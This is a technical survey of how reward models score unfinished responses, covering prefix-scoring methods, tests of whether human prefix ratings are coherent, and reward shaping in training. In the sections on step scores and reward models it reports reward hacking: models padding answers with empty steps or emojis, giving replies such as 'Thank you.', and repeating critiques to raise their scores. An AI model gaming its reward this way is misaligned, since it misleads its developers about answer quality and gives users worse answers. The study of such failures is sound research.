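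The theorem describes what training permits, but a real reward model might do better because it uses the same weights at every position, so some of what it learns about finished text could carry over to unfinished text. Rashid and colleagues checked this with 40 pairs of summaries. They cut ten pairs at 25% of their length, ten at 50% and ten at 75%, and left ten whole. Two people chose the summary in each pair that looked more promising to complete. Leaving out ties, the reward model agreed with them 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on the cut summaries and 80% of the time on the whole ones. Ten pairs per length are too few to tell weak skill from none, but Nikulkov found similar results on a larger scale. Halfway through two responses, ordinary reward models gave the preferred one the higher score 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% at the final token.

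### Copying the label to every prefix

The simplest fix is to copy the label from the finished texts to their prefixes. If people prefer text w to text l, Rashid and colleagues treat every prefix of w as preferred to the prefix of l with the same length. They admit that annotators would find partial texts hard to compare, so the copied labels are assumptions rather than recorded judgments.

They also show that, with unlimited data, the method should learn prefix scores whose difference gives the probability that a response starting with one prefix beats a response starting with the other in the dataset. Label copying therefore produces scores that predict which response will win.

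Rashid and colleagues (2025) show that this can go wrong with just three comparisons. In the loan question, suppose the best answer and two poor ones all start with opening B, "It depends on two numbers", while a decent answer starts with opening A, "Pay it off".

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Opening that gets the win |
|---|---|---|
| Best (starts with B) | Decent (starts with A) | B |
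| Decent (starts with A) | First poor answer (starts with B) | A |
| Decent (starts with A) | Second poor answer (starts with B) | A |

Each judgment is sensible, but B wins only one comparison in three. Training would therefore put B's score about 0.69 below A's, and a system that followed the scores would steer away from the best answer.

Rashid and colleagues object that the scores depend on how often each opening is followed by a good or bad continuation in the dataset. If annotators compared the best answer with the decent one nine more times, B would win 10 comparisons out of 12 and overtake A, even though no annotator's preferences had changed. This is a serious weakness when a developer picks comparisons for convenience, but less so if the dataset reflects how the model writes. A model that usually follows B with a poor answer should probably start with A, and B's original win rate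 of one in three is then a fair forecast.

Win rates between openings can also form a cycle even when preferences between finished answers do not. Suppose each of three openings leads to one of three answers with equal probability, and the answers' scores differ enough that the better answer almost always wins.

| Opening | Scores of its possible answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
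| E | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| F | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

D beats E in five of the nine possible pairings, E beats F in five, and F beats D in five. No set of prefix scores can reproduce those win rates. The convergence result from 2024 therefore needs the extra condition that win rates between prefixes fit a Bradley-Terry curve, which they may not do even if the preferences between finished answers fit one. Expected-completion value avoids the cycle and assigns the three openings equal scores.

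### Averaging over sampled completions

A developer can estimate that expected value by sampling completions, as with the mathematics labels based on how often a model reached the right answer. *FunPRM* (2026) attributes the method's popularity to the high cost of human labels for partial solutions. For open-ended text, the developer can instead score each completion with a reward model trained on preferences over whole texts, then average the scores.

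Estimates from sampled completions are noisy. If a prefix has a 50% chance of ending well, an estimate from eight completions will typically miss by about 18 percentage points, and reducing the typical error to 5 points takes about 100 completions for each such prefix. A trained model can pool evidence from similar prefixes. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* uses this approach, treating the chance of success as a hidden quantity to learn from a limited number of samples. Rashid and colleagues point out that a developer who switches to a new language model has to generate new completions and train the scorer again.

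The completions are also new texts that no annotator has judged. If the reward model overrates padding, prefixes that tend to lead to padding will score well too.

### Training for the best completion

Rashid and colleagues prefer to train for the best-completion value. Their training alternates between the ordinary loss on pairs of finished responses and a penalty on prefixes taken from preferred responses. The penalty is the squared gap between the prefix's score and the highest score among its possible next tokens, and it uses no preference labels. Their reward model scores every possible next token in one pass, so finding the highest score takes little compute. Generating 100 summaries took 5 minutes, compared with 31 minutes for label copying.

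The highest next score will often belong to a token that no annotator has seen in that position, so the score is a guess, and choosing the highest guess favours overestimates. If 50,000 possible tokens were all truly worth 0 and the model's estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate would be about 4. Errors like this could accumulate as training passes them back from later prefixes to earlier ones.

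Rashid and colleagues compared these approaches by using each to guide a language model. A separate reward model then scored the finished responses.

| Source of the prefix scores | Average reward, summaries | Average reward, dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Ordinary reward model | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Copied labels | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| Average completion | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| Best completion | 2.05 | 1.80 |

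The standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.19, so several of these gaps could be due to chance. The ordinary reward model did better than no guidance on both tasks, which suggests that its prefix scores contained some useful information even though its training didn't require them to. Label copying had only a small advantage over it here, but a larger one (2.36 against 1.57) in the 2024 experiments on summaries, which used different models.

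### Building the forecast into the reward model

Nikulkov estimates the average without generating any completions. His method, temporally coherent reward modelling, treats each finished response in a preference dataset as a sample completion of its own prefixes. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and adds two penalties, each summed over the prefixes of a response:

lookahead penalty = Σ (prefix score − final score)²

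smoothness penalty = Σ (prefix score − score one token later)²

The lookahead penalty pulls a prefix's score towards the average final score, because the average minimises mean squared error. Suppose half the responses in the dataset that start with a given prefix score 2 and the other half score 4. A prefix score of 3 is off by 1 every time, for a mean squared error of 1, while a score of 2 is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, for a mean squared error of 2.

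The smoothness penalty pulls each prefix's score towards the average of the scores one token later. The score at the last token is the final score, so working backwards from there, every prefix's score again becomes the average final score. These scores never rise or fall predictably, because a score that was expected to rise should already have been higher. In practice, the penalty also discourages the score from jumping at words that carry little information.

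With both penalties, training adjusts only the earlier score and treats the later one as fixed. If both could move, the final score might drift towards the early guesses. Each score would also settle halfway between the one before it and the expected next one, and so lag behind the text. In tests with lookahead alone, a penalty weight of 0.01 left accuracy on full responses at 92.7%, but a weight of 1 cut it to 72.8%.

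Nikulkov trained on 90% of a public dataset of roughly 80,000 preference pairs and tested on the rest. The table shows how often the preferred response got the higher score, both halfway through and at the end.

| Base model | Halfway, ordinary | Halfway, with penalties | At the end, ordinary | At the end, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
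| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

In the largest model, accuracy from half of each response rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy from the full responses stayed the same. The second half of the text then added less than 5 percentage points to accuracy.

In one example, a user asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response gives 10 where it should give 8. The ordinary reward model's score fluctuates throughout the response. With the penalties, the score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct numbers follow.

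How accurately a model can pick the preferred response from first halves depends on the dataset. A Llama version was right 84.6% of the time on new pairs from the dataset it was trained on, 71.1% on UltraFeedback (another preference dataset) and 58.0% on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. On full responses, its accuracy was 92.1%, 75.4% and 62.6% respectively, so most of the lost accuracy on the other two datasets came from moving to new data rather than from reading only half the text.

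A version trained on mathematics, with labels only for whether the final answer was right, scored 44.9 on the *ProcessBench* task of finding the first wrong step. A model trained on step labels scored 78.3. That model is about nine times as large, but size explains little of the gap, because a 7-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored 73.5. The task also suits step labels better, because Nikulkov cautions that his score is a forecast rather than a judgment of the prefix itself. If models usually notice and fix a mistake, a good forecast should barely fall when the mistake appears, even though an annotator would mark the step as wrong.

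The scores are also imperfect as forecasts. When a prefix's score was high, the final score tended to be even higher, so the early scores were too conservative and didn't reflect all the information in the text. Nikulkov also found that early scores were too low for preferred responses and too high for rejected ones, but even a perfect forecast would show that pattern. For example, a correct 50% forecast of heads will look too low for every coin toss that lands heads.

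Better prefix scores did not produce better responses when used in reinforcement learning. Training with them reduced peak memory by 27%, but an AI judge preferred the resulting model's responses 33.7% of the time and a conventionally trained model's responses 34.3% of the time.

### How much of a response the training needs

Another way to measure the information in openings is to discard the endings before training. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of both responses in each pair, along with the original label. They trained small reward models on the shortened data and tested them on the RewardBench benchmark.

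| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Keeping half of each response was generally enough, but keeping only a quarter lowered performance by 3 to 10 points. The improvement on RLHFlow came almost entirely from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 60% to 84%. Qi and colleagues suggest that cutting the text removes noise. That is possible, but a gain concentrated in one category is weak evidence that cutting helps in general.

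A language model's first words shape everything it writes afterwards, so its openings might reveal more about the finished text than a person's would. SHP was included because people wrote its responses, and their openings were just as useful for training.

Training a language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, produced a similar pattern. Before training, the model won 21.5% of comparisons with a standard baseline, adjusted for length. Training on full responses raised this to 24.9%, and training on the first halves raised it to 25.2%. Training on the first quarters did not improve it (21.1%).

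These tests don't show that a particular opening predicts its own ending, because a reward model could learn from openings that clear, accurate and polite text tends to win, and then apply this to a whole response. Nikulkov's halfway test is more direct, because the scorer sees only the first half of each response it ranks. Qi and colleagues ran a comparable test with scores calculated from two language models. The scores already agreed well with the preference labels early in a response, and agreed better as they covered more of the text.

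Openings reveal so much partly because the first sentence often contains the answer or a refusal, and the same writer usually produces the rest. Some annotators also skip endings, which would make labels for whole responses depend more on how they begin.

Qi and colleagues found that preference training changes a language model's word choices most at the start of a response and much less later. They regard this partly as a warning, because a developer who trains on openings alone could get good benchmark scores from a model whose later text has hardly improved.

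### Why later scores agree with the final score

Researchers also support prefix scoring by showing that partial scores correlate with final ones. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) had a language model respond to 50 prompts in blocks of 32 tokens and scored the text after each block with a reward model. The correlation with the final score was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's tau, which compares only the order of the scores, rose from 0.42 to 0.84.

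The high figure after the third block is almost guaranteed. Responses were limited to 128 tokens, so the first three blocks contain at least three-quarters of any response. A response of 96 tokens or fewer is complete by then, so its "partial" score is its final score.

This overlap alone can produce a substantial correlation. Suppose each of four blocks adds an independent random amount, of the same typical size, to the score. The first block then doesn't predict the later ones, but because it is part of the total, its correlation with the final score is √(1/4), or 0.50. After three blocks, the correlation is √(3/4), or about 0.87. The measured 0.51 is therefore no evidence that the opening predicts the rest of the text. The measured 0.97 is higher than this calculation gives, but that may be because later blocks affect the score less. Quamar and colleagues found that the variance of the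 scores was over 75% smaller at the fourth block than at the first.

The same caution applies to earlier results. Cheshmi and colleagues report that, for one reward model, scores halfway through a reasoning step explain 63% of the variation in scores at its end. If the two halves of a step were independent and contributed equally to the final score, the first half would explain 50%. Sun and colleagues found positive correlations between partial and final scores on 100 prompts. They compared only responses to the same prompt, so easy prompts couldn't inflate the result, but each partial response is still part of the final one. In all three studies, the same reward model also gave both scores. If it overrates a confident tone, it will do so in both the opening and the finished text, and the scores will agree for that reason.

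Quamar and colleagues have better evidence that openings matter. Their method generates several candidates for each block of text and keeps the one with the highest score. They held the total number of candidates at about 120 and varied how they divided them among the blocks. With Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school mathematics, an AI judge preferred the result to an unguided response 77% of the time when most of the candidates went to early blocks, 75% when they were spread evenly and 65% when most went to late blocks. For dialogues the figures were 78%, 76% and 72%. Choosing the opening carefully therefore improved the finished response, but this could be because a good opening led to a better ending or just because the opening is part of the response.

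### Predicting a preference that nobody has

Openings clearly contain a lot of information about which finished response will win, and developers can use it to forecast the winner. But the forecast can be accurate even if nobody prefers one opening to another. If the best writer in a dataset began every answer with "Great question!", the phrase would predict a win and prefixes containing it would score highly, even if every reader found it irritating.

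The labels behind these scores are judgments of finished responses. Nikulkov notes that developers get some preference labels from language models rather than people. The calculation would give the same prefix scores whatever annotators thought of the prefixes, even if they had no opinion of them. The scores would also rank prefixes that people can't compare.

Researchers can learn whether the scores match people's prefix preferences only by asking people about prefixes. Rashid and colleagues did this in their summary test, with two people and an ordinary reward model, and found agreement near chance. No published study seems to have repeated the test with scores from any of the repaired methods. Even if people disagreed with those scores, the scores could still be good forecasts, and a developer whose users see only the finished answer might reasonably keep using them.

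The disagreement would matter more for users who read a response as it appears. If a response makes the false claim about tax and later corrects it, an annotator who reads to the end may still rate it highly, so the prefix ending at the false claim can also get a high score.

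## How to test prefix judgments, and what inconsistent ones do to a model

People's ratings of prefixes can be steady without fitting their ratings of finished responses. Coherence requires that the two fit, and researchers can test this in three ways. In the examples below, readers rate every text from 0 to 10 and know that somebody else will finish the prefixes.

### Three tests of coherence

A range test applies Jeffrey's averaging condition by comparing a prefix's rating with the ratings of its extensions. Suppose a reader gives "It depends on two numbers" a 7. Researchers then reveal that the next sentence will be one of two, and the reader gives the longer text a 6 with one sentence and a 4 with the other. Whatever chance the reader assigns to each sentence, the average must lie between 4 and 6, so the 7 can't be a forecast of the longer text's rating.

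The test is exact only because there are just two extensions to consider. Nobody can list every extension of an ordinary prefix, and a sample may miss the one that justifies a high rating. If one extension in 20 is excellent, a random sample of 20 will miss all of the excellent ones about 36% of the time. Noisy ratings can also hide a real failure. If ten extensions are all worth 5 but their ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest rating will be about 6.5 on average. A prefix rated 6 would then wrongly seem to be in range. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking new readers to rate the top extension again.

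An average test compares a prefix's rating with the average rating of its completions, which must all come from one named writer. Readers see samples of the writer's work and rate the prefix. The writer then finishes it many times, and other readers rate the results. If the prefix's rating is a good forecast, it should equal the completions' average. Suppose many readers give the prefix an average of 6, while 20 completions average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of the completions' average is 2/√20, or about 0.45, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.5. Estimating that average to within half a point with 95% confidence would take about 60 completions.

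A rating of 7 might mean "good for an opening" when readers rate a prefix and "good" when they rate a finished answer. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by asking readers to estimate the chance that the finished response will beat a particular comparison answer. If readers say 70% but the writer's completions win only 52 times in 100, the readers are too optimistic.

In a drift test, researchers collect ratings at several points in many responses. The rating of one response should change as readers learn more about it, but the average across all the writer's responses should stay level. Suppose the average is about 5 at each of three cut-off points and 7 at the end. The readers may be taking off 2 points because the text is unfinished. A good forecaster who knew that ratings usually rise by 2 at the end would have added those points to the earlier ratings.

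The sample has to include the writer's bad responses, because winning responses tend to gain points between prefix and finished text even when readers forecast perfectly. Different people should rate each length, since rating a prefix can change how someone rates a longer version. High and low ratings should also be checked separately. If responses whose prefixes were rated 8 average 6.5 when finished, and those whose prefixes were rated 2 average 3.5, readers are reacting too strongly to openings, even if the overall average stays level.

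Drift can also occur in reward models. In an example from Nikulkov, a user asks for the capital of Italy and the response is "It is Rome". The score falls at "It is" and rises sharply at "Rome". Almost any competent writer would continue with "Rome", so a good forecast at "It is" should already have included most of that rise. It would take the same pattern across many responses to establish a general drift.

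The average test is the most demanding. Readers who pass it for every prefix will also pass the other two, apart from sampling error, but readers who pass the other two can still fail it. For example, a reader who gives every prefix a 5 passes the drift test if the writer's responses average 5, but fails the average test for any opening that usually leads to an 8.

A reader can fail these tests without being confused. Someone who judges only the visible words can reasonably give an opening a 7 and then lower the rating whichever sentence comes next. But a developer shouldn't use ratings that fail the tests as forecasts of the writer's finished work.

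### Why a shared ending is not a clean test

If we attach the same ending to two openings and ask which finished text is better, the answer can mislead us about the openings, because that ending may be likely after one and unlikely after the other. For example, both openings of the loan answer could continue with a good ending or a bad one, but the good ending might be more likely after one of them.

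| | Score with the good ending | Score with the bad ending | Chance of the good ending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 9 | 3 | 20% | 4.2 |
| Opening B | 8 | 2 | 80% | 6.8 |

A is better than B when both have the same ending, whichever ending that is, but B leads to a better answer on average because the good ending usually follows it. A reader can therefore prefer B as an opening and A in both comparisons of finished text without contradiction. Comparing the openings with a shared ending would be a fair test only if someone were going to attach that ending to whichever opening the reader chose.

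### The same ratings can be harmless or harmful

The damage from bad ratings depends on how a developer uses them. Suppose text P gets prefix ratings of 7, 7 and 7 but a final score of 3, while text Q gets prefix ratings of 4, 5 and 6 and a final score of 8. Q is the better answer, although P was rated higher at every prefix.

| How the developer uses the numbers | Text P | Text Q | Favoured text |
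|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the prefix ratings and the final score | 24 | 23 | P |
| Adds the changes in rating to the final score, with the start and end set to zero | 3 | 8 | Q |
| Discards the text with the lower first rating | Kept at 7 | Discarded at 4 | P |

When the developer rewards changes, P gains 7 at the first cut-off point, gains nothing at the next two and loses 7 at the end. Q gains 4, 1 and 1, then loses 6. Both sets of changes add up to zero, which leaves only the final scores.

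Discarding Q does the most damage, because Q then never reaches the score that would have corrected the mistake. P still leads 7 to 6 at the third cut-off point, so waiting until then wouldn't help. The risk also grows when a system discards candidates repeatedly. If each of four rounds has an independent 10% chance of wrongly removing the best candidate, that candidate survives all four only 66% of the time.

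The effect also depends on the kind of error. If readers take 2 points off every unfinished text, comparisons between unfinished texts stay the same, and so do totals based on changes. But if a developer adds up all the ratings, a response loses 2 points for each place it was cut off, which penalises responses with more cuts. A penalty only for broken sentences would also distort comparisons between prefixes.

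### Why rewarding changes preserves the best answer

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the general result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They gave a learner an extra reward at each step:

extra reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ is the potential, a number for each state, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. They proved that adding this reward doesn't change which policies are best. For text, the state is the prompt and the prefix, and the potential can be a reader's rating. When γ is 1, each intermediate rating is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is the potential at the end minus the potential at the prompt. If the potential at the end is always zero, every response to a prompt gains or loses the same amount, and their order can't change. For the same reason, the result holds when training includes a KL penalty.

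Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem that the theorem solves. A simulated bicycle loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If a developer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a forward move earns 2 and a backward move loses 1, so the bicycle can gain 1 point per round trip without ever reaching the goal. If the developer also subtracts 3 points for each move away from the goal, a round trip loses 2, as it did before the bonus. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which a learner with a badly designed bonus drove its bicycle in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

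The ratings don't have to be accurate, because even a wrong potential leaves the order of policies unchanged as long as it is zero at the end (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026). When people rate a whole prefix, the potential has to depend on everything that has happened so far, and *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that it can.

It is less clear what happens if the ratings change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly, but *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a proof that the guarantee can still hold. In the sum above, the number added on reaching a prefix has to match the number subtracted on leaving it. If a system adds one reader's 7 and later subtracts another reader's 5, 2 points remain. A developer can avoid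 this by storing one rating for each prefix and using it both times.

The theorem covers the best possible policy, but training may not find it. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, these extra rewards have the same effect as different starting estimates. Bad ratings therefore act like a bad first guess, and a learner may favour P's opening until it connects that opening with the 7 points it loses at the end. *TACO* (2026) uses changes of this kind to train models that call software tools, but does not claim a full guarantee, partly because its training method rescales rewards within groups of responses.

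### What step scores did in training

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a small language model on mathematics with a reward for correct final answers, and in some runs they added scores from a process reward model.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
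| Correct final answers only | 30.6% |
| Final answers plus the sum of step scores | 11.2% |
| Final answers plus changes in step scores | 30.7% |
| Final answers plus changes in capped step scores | 31.4% |

The 11.2% comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell further in later passes. The model had learned to add empty steps, some of them just one word or an emoji. In one example, a step containing only the word "nothing" scored 0.13 out of 1, which still added to the response's total score of 146.42.

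Rewarding changes in the step scores prevented this collapse, but it improved accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points over rewarding final answers alone. Most of the benefit came from keeping the step scores from doing harm. Capping high scores as well improved accuracy slightly more.

Their method doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because the first step's score remains in the total. It would give P a total of 7 + 3 = 10 and Q a total of 4 + 8 = 12. If Q's first rating were 1 instead of 4, P would win 10 to 9. This problem was smaller in the experiment, because a correct answer earned 5 points and the leftover score could be at most 1.

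In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a larger mathematics model with step scores from a reward model based on PRM800K. When they added up the scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. Checking final answers for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent this. When they used only the lowest step score, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and average accuracy rose to about 48%.

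P's lowest rating is 3 and Q's is 4, so this rule would also favour Q. But if Q's first rating were 2, P would win. The rule works best when one bad step ruins the answer, as often happens in mathematics, and much less well when a slow opening later proves worthwhile.

Even with this rule, the model eventually learned to exploit the reward model. Around training step 270, step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues trace this to replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday", or no reply at all. The reward model read from left to right, so its score for "Thank you" couldn't depend on whether the phrase was a harmless start to a solution or a useless complete answer.

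Checking final answers for a tenth of the problems kept this version stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one competition, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%, so the stability is better evidence that the checks help than the average gain is.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found a similar problem outside mathematics. It trained a model to write critiques and rewarded the model for matching human ones. Late in training, the model repeated the same critique many times, and the reward for its critiques rose while the reward for its final verdicts fell. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains more generally that a bonus at every step can favour longer behaviour or delay the ending.

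Bad token scores can do less damage when they have a smaller role. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model directly on preferences between finished responses and uses token scores only to adjust how strongly training moves each token's probability away from the reference model. A bad score can emphasize the wrong tokens, but it doesn't change which finished response people preferred. Zhu and colleagues report gains of up to 6.2 percentage points on one benchmark and say the method is robust to variations in the token scores.

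Trained models supplied the step scores in all these experiments. The results show how adding up scores can turn small errors into a collapse, but not how much harm inconsistent human ratings would do. To measure that, researchers would have to run the coherence tests on people's prefix ratings, then train some models on the ratings that passed and others on the ratings that failed.

### What a Bradley-Terry model does with a cycle

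Reward models can also lose information before language model training begins. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log odds that one item beats another equal the difference between their scores. The differences A − B, B − C and C − A always sum to zero, but the log odds here are about 0.69 each, or 2.08 in total. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that an exact fit exists only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle.

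The best fit gives all three texts the same score. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which uses a Bradley-Terry model to rank research proposals, describes the usual way to find the fit. Each text has a positive strength (e raised to the power of its score), which a computer updates repeatedly:

new strength = number of wins / Σ [comparisons with a rival / (own strength + rival's strength)]

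If people compare each pair three times, every text wins three of its six comparisons. With starting strengths of 1, the formula gives 3 / (3/2 + 3/2) = 1 for each text, so the strengths stay the same. The model therefore predicts even odds for every pair, although people favour one text in each pair by two to one.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every reader is consistent. One reader might rank three texts A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. Cycles also occur within one person's judgments. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) notes that studies of human choice have reported them, though researchers disagree about how common they are.

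Equal scores do limited damage, because they give training no reason to favour any of the three texts. Uneven data can do more damage. If annotators compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, and the win rates stay the same, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts that A will beat C 57% of the time, but people choose C 67% of the time. The developer's choice of comparisons has produced a ranking that the readers' preferences don't support.

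### Treating judgments of decisions as rewards

People may judge a passage by how good the writer's decisions were, while a developer mistakenly assumes that they are adding up rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that the developer then learns the optimal advantage. This is the negative of each decision's regret, so the best decision gets 0 and every worse one gets a negative number.

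If the developer learns these advantages exactly, using them as rewards doesn't change which answer is best. Suppose the best possible score for an answer is 8. One poor sentence lowers the best reachable score to 5, and a second lowers it to 3, which is the answer's final score. The advantages are −3 and −2, for a total of −5. An answer that scores 8 totals 0. Every answer's total is its final score minus 8, so ranking answers by total gives the same order as ranking them by final score. Knox and colleagues show that this is potential-based shaping with the best reachable value as the potential. These rewards can also speed up learning, because each decision gets immediate feedback.

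The harm comes from errors in the learned numbers. As in the delivery game, comparing passages of equal length can't rule out a constant added to every step. A positive constant makes the model ramble, and a negative one can make it stop too soon. For example, if every sentence loses 0.5, a one-sentence answer with an advantage of −1 scores −1.5 and beats a flawless four-sentence answer, which scores −2.

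Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences in 90 small grid worlds. They compared treating the learned numbers as rewards with choosing the action that had the highest number. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers correctly predicted which method would do better from whether the best behaviour should end and whether the learned numbers around the best available loop added up to a positive or negative total. A positive total encourages a learner to continue forever, while a negative one encourages it to stop.

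The mistake therefore does little harm when the highest learned number in each situation is close to zero. Knox and colleagues brought these numbers closer to zero by including clips that continued past the end of the task, where every reward is zero. A developer working with text could similarly compare answers that have ended with answers that keep going. In ordinary RLHF, the constant is harmless because each response gets one score and the constant shifts every response to a prompt by the same amount.

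### Which remedies help with which uses

Naming the writer who will continue the text is useful when a developer wants forecasts. Readers then have a definite question to answer, and researchers know which completions to use in an average test. Readers also need to see the writer's work, since most people learn very little from a model's name. The developer has to repeat the test as training changes the writer, especially if the system discards text. Old ratings are less dangerous if the developer rewards only changes in them.

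Asking only about properties visible so far is a better remedy when the words themselves matter. A reader can answer "Has this response stated anything false?" without imagining an ending, and the physicians who rated medical answers agreed well about the correctness of single sentences. But a developer should count each flaw only once. If readers rate a response after each of its eleven sentences and the first sentence makes a false claim, adding up their ratings would penalize that claim eleven times. Rewarding every sentence without a flaw would instead let the model earn more reward by adding harmless sentences.

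A "can't tell" option keeps forced guesses out of the data, but the developer must decide how to use that answer. Recording it as a tie pulls the two scores together, while leaving the pair out means the scores depend on what the reward model learned from other pairs. The option is most useful when the system is about to discard text, because it can keep both candidates until readers have more to judge. With P and Q, that would take some extra computation but could keep the better answer from being discarded. The option won't help when readers are confident but wrong, because they won't choose it.

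Checking prefix scores against finished texts is the only one of these remedies that can catch a confident but mistaken forecast. The check has to include some texts that the system would normally discard. Otherwise the developer sees only how the kept texts turned out and never learns that Q would have scored 8. Suppose a developer finishes 200 randomly chosen discarded responses and finds that 30 are better than the response the user received. Then about 15% of the system's discards are mistakes, and the developer can wait longer before discarding or keep more candidates.

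The final scores need checking too if they come from a reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained language models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Prefix scores could predict such a reward model's final scores perfectly and still lead to worse answers, so people should judge at least some of the finished texts.
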